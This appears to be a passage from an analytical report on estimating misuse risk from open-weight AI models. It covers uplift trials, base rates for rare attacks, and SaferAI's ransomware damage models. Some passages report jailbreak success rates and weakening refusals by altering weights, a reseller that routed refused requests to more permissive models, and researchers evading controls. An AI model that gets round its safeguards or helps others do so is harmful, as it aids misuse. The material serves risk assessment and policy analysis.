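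*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so these results need independent confirmation. The exact percentage matters less than it appears to when weights are open, because anyone who has them can alter the model instead of using such techniques to get past its safeguards. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 itself and, according to Kumari, found that it could weaken the refusals while the model still performed most normal tasks.

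The government institutes did not repeat OpenAI's worst-case approach in their published tests. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but left every model's trained refusals in place. It describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly. Estimates should therefore allow for a somewhat more capable model than the one tested, especially when the attackers are well funded.

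### What people achieve with a model

Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone, but many attacks also require a person to act on its advice. Researchers therefore give one group access to a model and a similar group only the internet, then measure the difference in their results, which is called uplift.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to an AI group or an internet-only group and gave them a series of laboratory tasks that model work with viruses. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). Parry and colleagues showed this result to their forecasters.

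The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation from the four and five successes gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the groups' completion rates, so the finding of "no significant difference" is consistent with AI doubling the rate. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22% or more.

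By pooling the results of the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated more precisely that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the statistical model and the data) from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 86% chance that AI helped and a 14% chance that it at least doubled success. It is also plausible that AI reduced success, because wrong answers from the models sometimes delayed participants. The estimate deserves some caution because the researchers added this analysis after the trial's planned comparison.

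A smaller laboratory trial gave a similar result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The trial showed some sign that AI helped, but ten people are far too few to establish that it did.

AI has helped people much more with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight biology benchmarks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But they did worse than the models alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models' ability. The contrast with Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that knowledge is not the main obstacle for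 a novice in a laboratory, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

People with training may gain more from AI than novices do. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists planned complex biological work. Those with the model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No laboratory trial of experienced people appears to have been published by mid-2026. This gap is serious because someone who already has the practical skills might need only the kind of help that AI gives best.

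Refusals can also distort a trial, so trials without them are more relevant to an open-weight estimate. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant benefit from AI for people planning a simulated attack, but their participants used public models that sometimes refused to help. OpenAI avoided part of this problem in a 2024 study of 50 experts and 50 students, which randomly assigned some participants to use a research version of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails and the rest to use only the internet. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher, but the gains weren't statistically significant.

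### From a test result to a step probability

To use any of these results, the estimator has to match the test to a step in the tree. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack, the attacker starts inside the network, a route to the goal has been deliberately included, and there are no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. In the train example, its result could help estimate only the 0.3 chance of reaching the control systems after entry, not the 0.5 chance of getting in or the 0.2 chance of escaping detection. It may overstate even the chance of reaching the control systems, because a real network might have no such route.

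The small sample also leaves a wide range of uncertainty here. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Differences between the simulation and a real network add further uncertainty.

A trial of human uplift usually provides a ratio, which the estimator has to apply to a starting probability. Suppose novices have a 20% chance of passing some laboratory step without AI. Based on Hong and colleagues' estimate, using the model would change that to 28%, with a range from 15% to 52%. If only half of the attackers would use the model, the average chance across all of them is 24%, with a range from 17% to 36%.

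The ratio may not carry over to more skilled attackers. Someone who already succeeds 60% of the time can't improve by a factor of 2.62, because the result would exceed 100%. Analysts often avoid this problem by using odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The novices' odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.39, a factor of 1.56. Applying that factor to the skilled attacker raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, which is a probability of 70%. Multiplying the probability by 1.4 would have given 84%. Using odds keeps the probability below 100%, but nobody has shown that AI changes the odds by the same factor for novices and skilled attackers.

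Uncertainty grows when the same ratio applies to several steps. For three such laboratory tasks in a row, a factor of 1.42 each gives a combined factor of 2.9, with an interval of 0.4 to 18. The analyst should raise or lower all three factors together because they share one unknown ratio. Treating them as independent would let high and low values cancel out and make the final range too narrow. If a trial measured the whole sequence, the analyst should check the combined factor against its result. Hong and colleagues' completion rates make a factor much above 2.8 look unlikely for their sequence.

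The last adjustment, for newer models, relies most on judgement. Suppose an estimator gives a 70% chance that the 28% still holds for the novices' step and a 30% chance that newer models raise it to 50%. The weighted average is about 35%. Only the 28% comes from a trial, so the estimator should report the other assumptions separately and replace them when someone repeats the trial with newer models.

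## Setting base rates when incidents are few or unseen

A trial may show that a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.4, but the estimator still needs a starting rate to multiply. This usually comes from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened per year or per attempt. There are plenty of records of cyberattacks, but Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. There are almost no cases from which to estimate a base rate for biological attacks that depended on a released AI model.

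### What the records count

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mainly on news stories. They include an event only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. They are a good source of examples, but the number of entries rises with press interest as well as with harm.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group keeps a larger record. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) analyses more than 12,000 cases from it, including the use of Google's Gemini models by known state-linked groups. Each case is an attempt to use AI in an attack, though the paper sometimes calls them cyber incidents. Some are as modest as looking up a publicly reported software flaw or asking for a more persuasive fraudulent email. The researchers used the cases to choose seven typical kinds of attack and to see at which stages attackers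 turn to AI, and the data suit both purposes well. To get an annual rate of harm from them, an estimator would also need to know how many attempts succeeded and over what period.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases involve scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments, but Anthropic's filters restricted the work to the company's weakest models. In another, a user had Claude draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines and treatments. It also chose cases that were notable rather than typical. The five cases therefore can't be treated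 as a count of attempted attacks or used to calculate a rate.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Multiplying by 12 to get 420 a year would count projects lasting more than a month more than once.

Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, compared with the 1.45 million Anthropic had reported for the previous half-year. Misuse may have grown, but probably not eightfold in six months. Better detection also raises the count, a single operation can add thousands of accounts, and Anthropic can ban an account for any breach of its terms, including use from a country it doesn't serve.

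Terrorism records mostly describe attacks that took place, but someone still has to decide what counts as an event. *Rare Events* (2009), by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, uses a database of 28,445 terrorist events between 1968 and mid-2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. The database counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events because they happened at three locations. JASON also doubted whether the anthrax letters of 2001 were bioterrorism, because it attributed them to a government employee rather than a terrorist group. So few biological attacks are on record that one such decision can noticeably change the rate.

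### Why most documented misuse involves closed models

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank. Criminals may prefer closed models because they are usually stronger and need no special hardware. But misuse of closed models may also be documented more often, because their developers can see what users do and developers of open models can't. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all published reports of misuse in 2026.

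This difference alone could produce the pattern. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with open ones. If providers discover 40 of the closed-model campaigns and outside investigators discover five of the open-model ones, 89% of the documented cases will involve closed models. An analyst who knew both discovery rates could recover the true totals by dividing 40 by 0.4 and 5 by 0.05. But the estimate for open models would be unreliable, because one more discovery would raise it by 20 campaigns. In practice, nobody knows the discovery rate for open models.

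Misuse can also move to where a provider can't see it. Anthropic found a reseller service, with many virologists among its customers, whose operator had set it up to send requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. In another case, a defence researcher in China used Claude alongside a separate model that ran on an internal network. A ban or a stronger filter may therefore reduce the misuse a provider sees by more than it reduces misuse overall.

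### Estimating a rate from zero events

If a certain kind of attack hasn't happened in 25 years of complete records, its true rate could still be well above zero, because a rare event can easily go 25 years without happening.

An analyst can at least rule out high rates. By the same exponential formula as for the train attack, the chance of seeing none is exp(−rate × years). This falls to 5% when the rate multiplied by the years is about 3, so:

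*95% upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ years without an event*

For 25 years without an attack, the upper bound is 0.12 attacks a year. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no attacks in that time would be less than 5%. The bound isn't a best estimate, since a rate of one attack in 10,000 years would fit the record better.

A best estimate requires a prior, which is how plausible the analyst considered each rate before looking at the record. Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial and uses a prior in which every annual probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without an event, it gives a probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) for an event in the next year. For 25 years, that is 1 ÷ 27, or 3.7%.

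The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to very low rates. For a steady rate, it has the same effect as adding half an event to the record, so 25 years without an attack give a mean estimate of 0.5 ÷ 25, or 0.02 attacks a year. An analyst with other evidence that such attacks are rare might choose a prior worth half an event in 50 years. Adding the 25 years without an attack makes that half an event in 75 years, or about 0.007 attacks a year.

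| Method | Result after 25 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 0.12 attacks a year |
| Laplace's rule | 3.7% chance of an attack next year |
| Jeffreys prior | Mean of 0.02 attacks a year |
| Prior worth half an event in 50 years | Mean of 0.007 attacks a year |

The three estimates below the bound use the same record but differ by more than a factor of five, because the prior largely determines the answer when there are no events to count.

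How an analyst divides up the problem can matter even more. Suppose that in 25 years nobody had attacked with any of the 28 biological agents in the Department of Homeland Security's assessment. Laplace's rule gives a 3.7% chance of an attack next year if the analyst applies it to all the agents together. If the analyst applies it to each agent separately and combines the results, the chance of at least one attack is 65%, because giving each agent its own prior adds 28 imaginary attacks to the record instead of one.

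The start date can also bias the result. The anthrax letters killed five people in 2001 and, according to Transformer, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. If an analyst counts attacks at least that deadly, starting just after the letters, there will be none in about 25 years, and the Jeffreys estimate will be 0.02. Starting a year earlier gives one attack in 26 years and raises the estimate to 0.058. Starting right after the last disaster will always make the risk look lower, so the analyst should choose the date on other grounds, such as when reliable records began.

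### Events that nobody noticed

So far the calculations have assumed that every event would enter the record. If people would notice and correctly attribute only one event in five, 25 years of records provide as much information as five complete years, and the upper bound rises from 0.12 to 0.6 attacks a year. The general correction is:

*effective exposure = years × probability that an event would enter the record*

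The probability that an attack is detected depends on the harm. Everybody would notice if a city's trains stopped for a day, but investigators might never learn whether the attackers had used AI. Anthropic points out that investigators might also mistake some deliberate disease outbreaks for natural ones. To estimate marginal risk, the estimator needs to know how many attacks people would miss, but not which attacks involved the model.

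The detection rate is often uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records include every event and a 50% chance that they include only one in five. The correct upper bound is about 0.46, because an empty record is a sign that detection may be poor. Using the average detection rate of 60% would give a bound of only 0.2.

### Two quiet years after a release

Most of a 25-year record predates useful AI models, so it can help set the baseline but can't show what a release has changed. If the developer published the weights two years ago, only those two years are relevant. Even with full detection, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 attacks a year. If attacks take six months to come to light, only 18 months of the record count and the bound rises to 2 a year. If four out of five attacks would also go undetected, the bound rises to 10 a year.

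A prior prevents such wild figures, but then the two years hardly affect the estimate. Analysts often describe an unknown rate with a gamma distribution, because they can read its two parameters as a number of events and a number of years. Updating it takes only addition:

*mean rate = (prior events + observed events) ÷ (prior years + observed years)*

A prior equivalent to half an attack in 50 years has a mean of 0.010 attacks per year. After two years without an attack, the mean falls to 0.5 ÷ 52, or 0.0096. One attack in those two years would have raised it to 1.5 ÷ 52, or 0.029, about three times the starting value.

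A few years without an attack also do not settle whether a release was dangerous. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the release left the annual rate of attacks at 0.01 and that it raised the rate to 0.05. After two years without an attack, the probability that it raised the rate falls only from 50% to 48%. It would take about 75 years without an attack for the odds against an increase to reach 20 to 1. The absence so far of a catastrophe caused by open models is therefore very weak evidence about rare disasters. Absence of harm is much stronger evidence when the predicted harm is common. For example, two years without any increase in ransomware attacks would refute a prediction of ten extra attacks a month.

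Years are also a poor measure of exposure when a release changes how many people are able to attack. Suppose that 100,000 people had the necessary skill throughout the 25 years. That is 2.5 million person-years without an attack, which gives an upper bound of 1.2 attacks per million person-years. If a release then gives the skill to 900,000 more people, the bound rises from 0.12 attacks a year to 1.2.

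This assumes that the newcomers are as likely to attack as people who already had the skill. According to Transformer, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so nearly all skilled people must be unwilling to attack or held back by something else. People who could attack only with a model's help might be more willing, since they haven't spent years building a career that an attack would destroy, but the record of trained biologists can't show whether they are.

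### Choosing a reference class

An estimator who finds too few events can widen the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. A wider class contains more events, but they are less like the event in question. The table shows three classes for the train attack, with invented counts and a Jeffreys prior for each.

| Reference class | Events on record | Mean rate per year | 95% credible interval |
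|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks that stopped a city's trains | 0 in 2 years | 0.25 | 0.0002 to 1.3 |
| All cyberattacks that stopped a city's trains | 1 in 20 years | 0.075 | 0.005 to 0.23 |
| Cyberattacks that stopped any public service, assuming 2% hit trains | 40 in 20 years | 0.04 | 0.029 to 0.054 |

The class with no events has the highest mean because the prior's half event is spread over only two years. Widening the class replaces uncertainty about the count with uncertainty about how well the class fits. The widest class has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval treats the 2% share of attacks that hit trains as exact. If the share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, the rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.16.

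An event tree gives an independent check. The tree for the train attack gave an estimate of 0.06 successes a year before the release, well within that range. If the estimate had been five a year, the analyst would have needed to look for a mistake in the tree or in the choice of class. Analysts can also use different reference classes for different steps, as *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does for events without precedent.

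A wide class can even show how likely the next event is to be of a new kind. National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) summarises a talk on this by Alon Orlitsky, an engineering professor. He described the Good–Turing formula, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. In its simplest form:

*chance that the next event is of a new kind = number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events*

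If 200 recorded cases of AI misuse include ten methods that appear only once, the chance that the next recorded case will involve a new method is about 5%. An analyst could use this figure as a starting point for the event tree's leak term, which covers routes to harm that the tree omits.

Orlitsky and his students tested the formula on more than 50,000 terrorist events in about 12,000 cities. They used each year's attacks to predict the number in the next year, including for cities with few or no earlier attacks, and the predictions matched the later counts well. But Orlitsky told the National Academies workshop that nobody can predict a nuclear war this way, because it is a single event that either happens or doesn't. He also said these methods fail in some competitive situations, which is a concern when attackers adapt to defences. So the formula is more useful for common kinds of misuse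 than for one particular catastrophe.

### Near misses and failed plots

Analysts can also learn from attacks that failed. Suppose that no attack succeeded in 25 years, but five reached the final step. If other evidence suggests that the final step works one time in ten, the estimated rate is (5 ÷ 25) × 0.1, or 0.02 successes a year. The Jeffreys prior gave the same figure for an empty record, but this estimate uses five observed events, and the uncertainty from counting them runs only from about 0.006 to 0.047. The one-in-ten figure is the weak point and needs separate evidence, because five failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 45% at the final step.

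JASON recommended collecting such evidence for bioterrorism by compiling hoaxes, expressions of intent and purchases of restricted materials, and checking whether they correlated with failed attempts and small attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why this could help. Its biological attack near Tokyo in 1993 failed because of a technical mistake. Two years later it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people. An analyst who counted only successful attacks would have recorded nothing in 1993, although the cult had already shown that it wanted to kill many people.

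Failed plots can be misleading evidence too. JASON warned that groups may hide or exaggerate their abilities. The number of foiled plots also depends on policing. If the police used to stop 40 of every 100 plots and now stop 80, foiled plots have doubled while plots that go ahead have fallen by two-thirds. An analyst who measured danger by the number of foiled plots would wrongly conclude that it had doubled.

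Anthropic's biological cases are much further from harm than a failed attack. They show that some capable researchers want help from advanced models and will evade controls to get it. This could slightly raise an estimate of how many people would use a released model for dangerous research, but it is weak evidence of how many would attack anyone.

### When one event outweighs the rest

Expected harm depends on the average harm per event as well as the rate of events. When harm is heavy-tailed, with a few huge events accounting for much of the total, past averages are usually too low. Suppose that 99% of attacks cost $1 million, 0.9% cost $100 million and 0.1% cost $10 billion. The true average is $11.9 million. But a record of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of including no $10 billion attack, and the expected average is then only about $1.9 million. If another 100 attacks also included none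 that large, the low estimate would look more reliable but be no more accurate.

Deaths from terrorist attacks appear to follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which events of at least a given size become rarer by a constant factor each time that size increases tenfold. The factor is about 24 in the curve that JASON took from work by Clauset and colleagues. The 2001 attack on New York killed 2,749 people, while the 2004 Beslan school siege, another of the deadliest attacks in the data, killed about 400. If deaths followed a bell curve, the New York attack would look unforeseeable.

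JASON used the power law to calculate how surprising an attack that killed 2,749 people was. Under the power law, each deadly attack has a 0.0000282 probability of killing at least that many. Multiplying by the 9,101 deadly attacks on record gives 0.257 expected attacks of that size, which means a 23% chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.257)). With about 2,400 deadly attacks expected in the following decade, the chance of another on that scale was about 7%.

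The data included the New York attack, so the 23% shows that the curve can accommodate the attack, but not that anyone could have predicted it. JASON also noted that the calculation for the next decade assumes attacks continue at the same rate, and that the single curve mixes weapons with different distributions and can't reflect a type of attack that has never happened, such as nuclear terrorism. For the same reason, the curve can't reflect an attack that only AI made possible.

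Later history provides little evidence for or against the curve. RUSI noted in September 2026 that no attack of comparable scale had followed in 25 years. At JASON's rate, the chance of no such attack in that period was 84%.

If the tail is heavy enough, even the true average depends on the size of the worst possible event. The exponent behind the factor of 24 is 1.38. If it were 0.8, raising the largest possible death toll from 10,000 to one million would nearly triple the average number of deaths per attack. No realistic record could show which maximum was right. An estimator should therefore state the assumed maximum and give separate probabilities for several sizes of harm, because a single average would hide how much of the result comes from events nobody has seen.

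### Do such probabilities have any basis?

JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have never occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that researchers can test. In a defence white paper, NSI accepted that rare events are almost impossible to predict, but was more hopeful that people could learn to anticipate them better.

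Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the six-step framework for marginal risk, made a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing similar past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. No past event is similar enough. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they can draw on thousands of small impacts and a good understanding of the physics, but AI has no comparable theory. Personal judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts (12%) was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters.

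A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates for rare events are accurate, because someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse.

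Narayanan and Kapoor give restrictions on open models as an example of why this matters. They think a government owes a better justification than a guess to the people such rules burden, who would otherwise benefit from the models.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy because they make forecasters accountable and complement other tools such as scenario planning. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, objected that the same uncertainty applies to their own claims. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

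The objection about track records is the most serious for release decisions, because it applies to any very small probability, not only that of extinction. The objection about past cases is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to extinction and public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies. Ransomware has a long record, so an estimator can calculate a base rate and test it against next year's attacks. An engineered epidemic is much closer to the cases they discuss, although researchers can test some of the steps that lead to one.

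A developer that declines to estimate the probability of harm still makes a judgement about it when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose releasing a model would bring $10 million in benefits and might cause a $10 billion disaster. Publishing the weights then makes sense only if it raises the probability of the disaster by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer that publishes them without an estimate is acting as if the increase were below that level.

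The estimator can answer much of the objection by showing how much the estimate depends on assumptions. For the attack that hasn't happened in 25 years, the three priors give between 0.007 and about 0.04 attacks a year. The record rules out rates above 0.12 if it is complete, but only rates above 0.6 if people would recognise just one attack in five. A decision that would be the same at 0.007 and at 0.6 doesn't need a better base rate. If the decision would change within that range, the estimator should say which assumption it depends on.

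## Estimating cyberattack damage with expert judgement

Records of past attacks can give a starting rate, but they can't show how much damage attackers would do with a model they don't have yet, so estimators ask experts. The most detailed published example for cyberattacks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which researchers at SaferAI and outside partners modelled nine kinds of attack. They warn against basing decisions on the exact figures, but following one scenario shows where each number comes from and which ones matter most.

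### Ransomware against small firms, without AI

In the scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group enters through a flaw in a company's internet-facing software, copies the company's data and encrypts its files. It then demands a ransom for unlocking the files and keeping the data private.

SaferAI first estimated the damage without useful AI. Nobody keeps a register of the groups behind these attacks, so the researchers started from a larger number and narrowed it down. They assumed that about 700 affiliates (criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others) were active, and that about 200 of these were ten-person groups. They then estimated that 40% of the 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

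They compared three estimates of the number of attempts. A group of ten has enough staff for about 150 attacks a year. They estimated 350 from past successes and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the limit on staff time.

They divided each attempt into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Preparation always succeeds in this model, which leaves nine steps that can fail:

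| Step | Most likely chance of success | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run their own programs there | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important systems and files | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
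| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the nine most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. A successful attack then costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The average ransom is $550,000, but only about 30% of victims pay, so ransoms add $165,000 per attack. The expected damage is therefore:

*10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $815,000 = about $104 million a year*

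SaferAI rounds the damage per attack to $0.8 million and gets $102 million.

The number of groups is the most uncertain figure. Varying only this figure across its 90% range, from 1 to 40, changes the total from about $10 million to more than $400 million. The share of victims who pay matters much less. A survey by the security company Sophos put it at 56% or more, but raising it from 30% to 56% would increase the total by only 18%, because most of the damage is recovery cost.

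As a check, the researchers scaled up their groups' ransom income to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year. Recorded ransom payments worldwide came to $813 million in 2024. The match is encouraging, but it tests only the product of the parameters, so twice as many groups making half as many attempts each would give the same result.

The figure for past successes shows how wrong a single parameter could be. The researchers assumed three to four successful attacks per person per year, or about 35 for a group of ten, partly because the ransomware operation LockBit had about three victims a year for each affiliate. But if LockBit's affiliates were whole groups, which is how the paper defines the term elsewhere, the figure for a group would be about three. The model's own figure is about 13 (200 × 0.064).

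### The same attack with AI

SaferAI then estimated the same parameters for attackers using AI at two levels of ability, which it defined by performance on two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The first level represents the best AI of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second level is a model that can reliably do every task in both.

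| Parameter | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that can do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Enter the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Run their own programs | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Pass the other four steps | 59% | 59% | 59% |
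| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Damage per year** | **$104 million** | **$245 million** | **$555 million** |

The AI figures for groups, attempts, individual steps and damage come from language models that SaferAI used to simulate experts. SaferAI didn't ask for new estimates of the four steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, so those stay fixed. The success rates and annual totals in the AI columns don't appear in the paper. They were calculated by multiplying the most likely values, and they are useful for comparing the columns but aren't forecasts.

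The higher chance of success increases the damage more than any other factor. With late-2025 AI, the chance of success rises by a factor of 1.6, the number of groups by 1.2, and both attempts and damage per success by 1.1. With the stronger model, the chance of success rises by a factor of 2.1 and the number of groups by 1.8. No single step of an attack improves by more than 28%, but the chance of success more than doubles because the improvements multiply.

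The paper's own totals come from Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every uncertain input at random many times. With late-2025 AI, the most likely annual damage is $103 million, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With the stronger model, the most likely figure is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, while the $102 million baseline is a product of separate most likely values, so the small difference between them does not show that AI adds almost no damage.

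In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated average damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. The largest increase was in damage from amateurs who send fraudulent emails. The parameter that contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies.

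Part of that fall comes from the way the simulated experts gave their ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI used a distribution with this average:

*average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6*

Suppose the baseline estimate has a low of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a high of 80, for an average of 20. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 12 but gives a narrow range of 8 to 16. The average falls to 12, although the expert predicted an increase. An analyst who finds that AI reduces risk should check whether a narrower range produced the result before looking for a real cause.

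### The IDEA protocol

For the ransomware scenario, nine human cybersecurity experts also gave estimates. They answered the kind of question described earlier: if this is the hardest task a model can solve, how likely is an attacker with full access to it to succeed at this step? SaferAI organised their work with the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private first estimate, with reasons.
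2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers and talk about where they differ. They don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Each estimate has four parts. An expert might give a best guess of 40%, a lowest plausible value of 25%, a highest of 60%, and 80% confidence that the true value lies between 25% and 60%. The analyst then fits a probability distribution that places 80% of its probability in that range. The protocol lets experts state their own confidence because earlier research found that they are less overconfident when they do so than when everyone is asked for a range with a fixed confidence level, such as 90%.

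Expert estimation takes a lot of work. The scenario has ten parameters that AI might change and five levels of difficulty for each, so every expert made 50 estimates per round, or 200 numbers. Murray and colleagues say one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine accepted, so it used language models for the other eight scenarios.

### Combining the answers

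To combine the answers, SaferAI picks one expert at random for each run of the simulation and takes every parameter from that expert, which keeps each expert's view of the attack intact. Averaging each parameter across the experts first could produce an attack scenario that none of them expects. As in the train example, it would also underestimate the total if the experts who predict more attackers also predict a higher chance of success.

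The method gives every expert equal weight, so one very high answer can dominate the average. If eight experts expect damage of $100 million and a ninth expects $10 billion, the average is $1.2 billion and the median is $100 million. Similarly, in the human panel's ransomware scenario, the average estimate of damage with AI was above the range that held the middle half of the estimates. A decision-maker should therefore see the median and the individual answers as well as the average.

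### From Cybench scores to one step of an attack

Earlier in the year, SaferAI's researchers had tried the approach on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a crime group would be to create working malware for an attack on a large American company. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

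The experts considered five Cybench tasks. The fastest human team in the original competitions had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

That last range is wide mostly because two discussion groups disagreed. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them greatly. The second group thought competition problems are too tidy to represent real malware, which involves many connected difficulties. They also thought few criminals know how to use a model well.

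The answers for the second-hardest task show the split clearly:

| | First estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Second group | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together, but it could not do the same between the groups because they talked separately. The five final answers average 48%, although no expert gave that figure. If the first group had had two members and the second three, the average would have been about 43%. With so few experts, the result depends partly on who accepted the invitation.

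Murray and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Experts had only 15 minutes for each task, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Two more experts misread the question, so the researchers excluded their answers. They also conclude that more competition-style benchmarks wouldn't settle the disagreement. Uplift trials would address it more directly, since the two groups disagreed about what a benchmark score means, not about the score.

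### Language models as estimators

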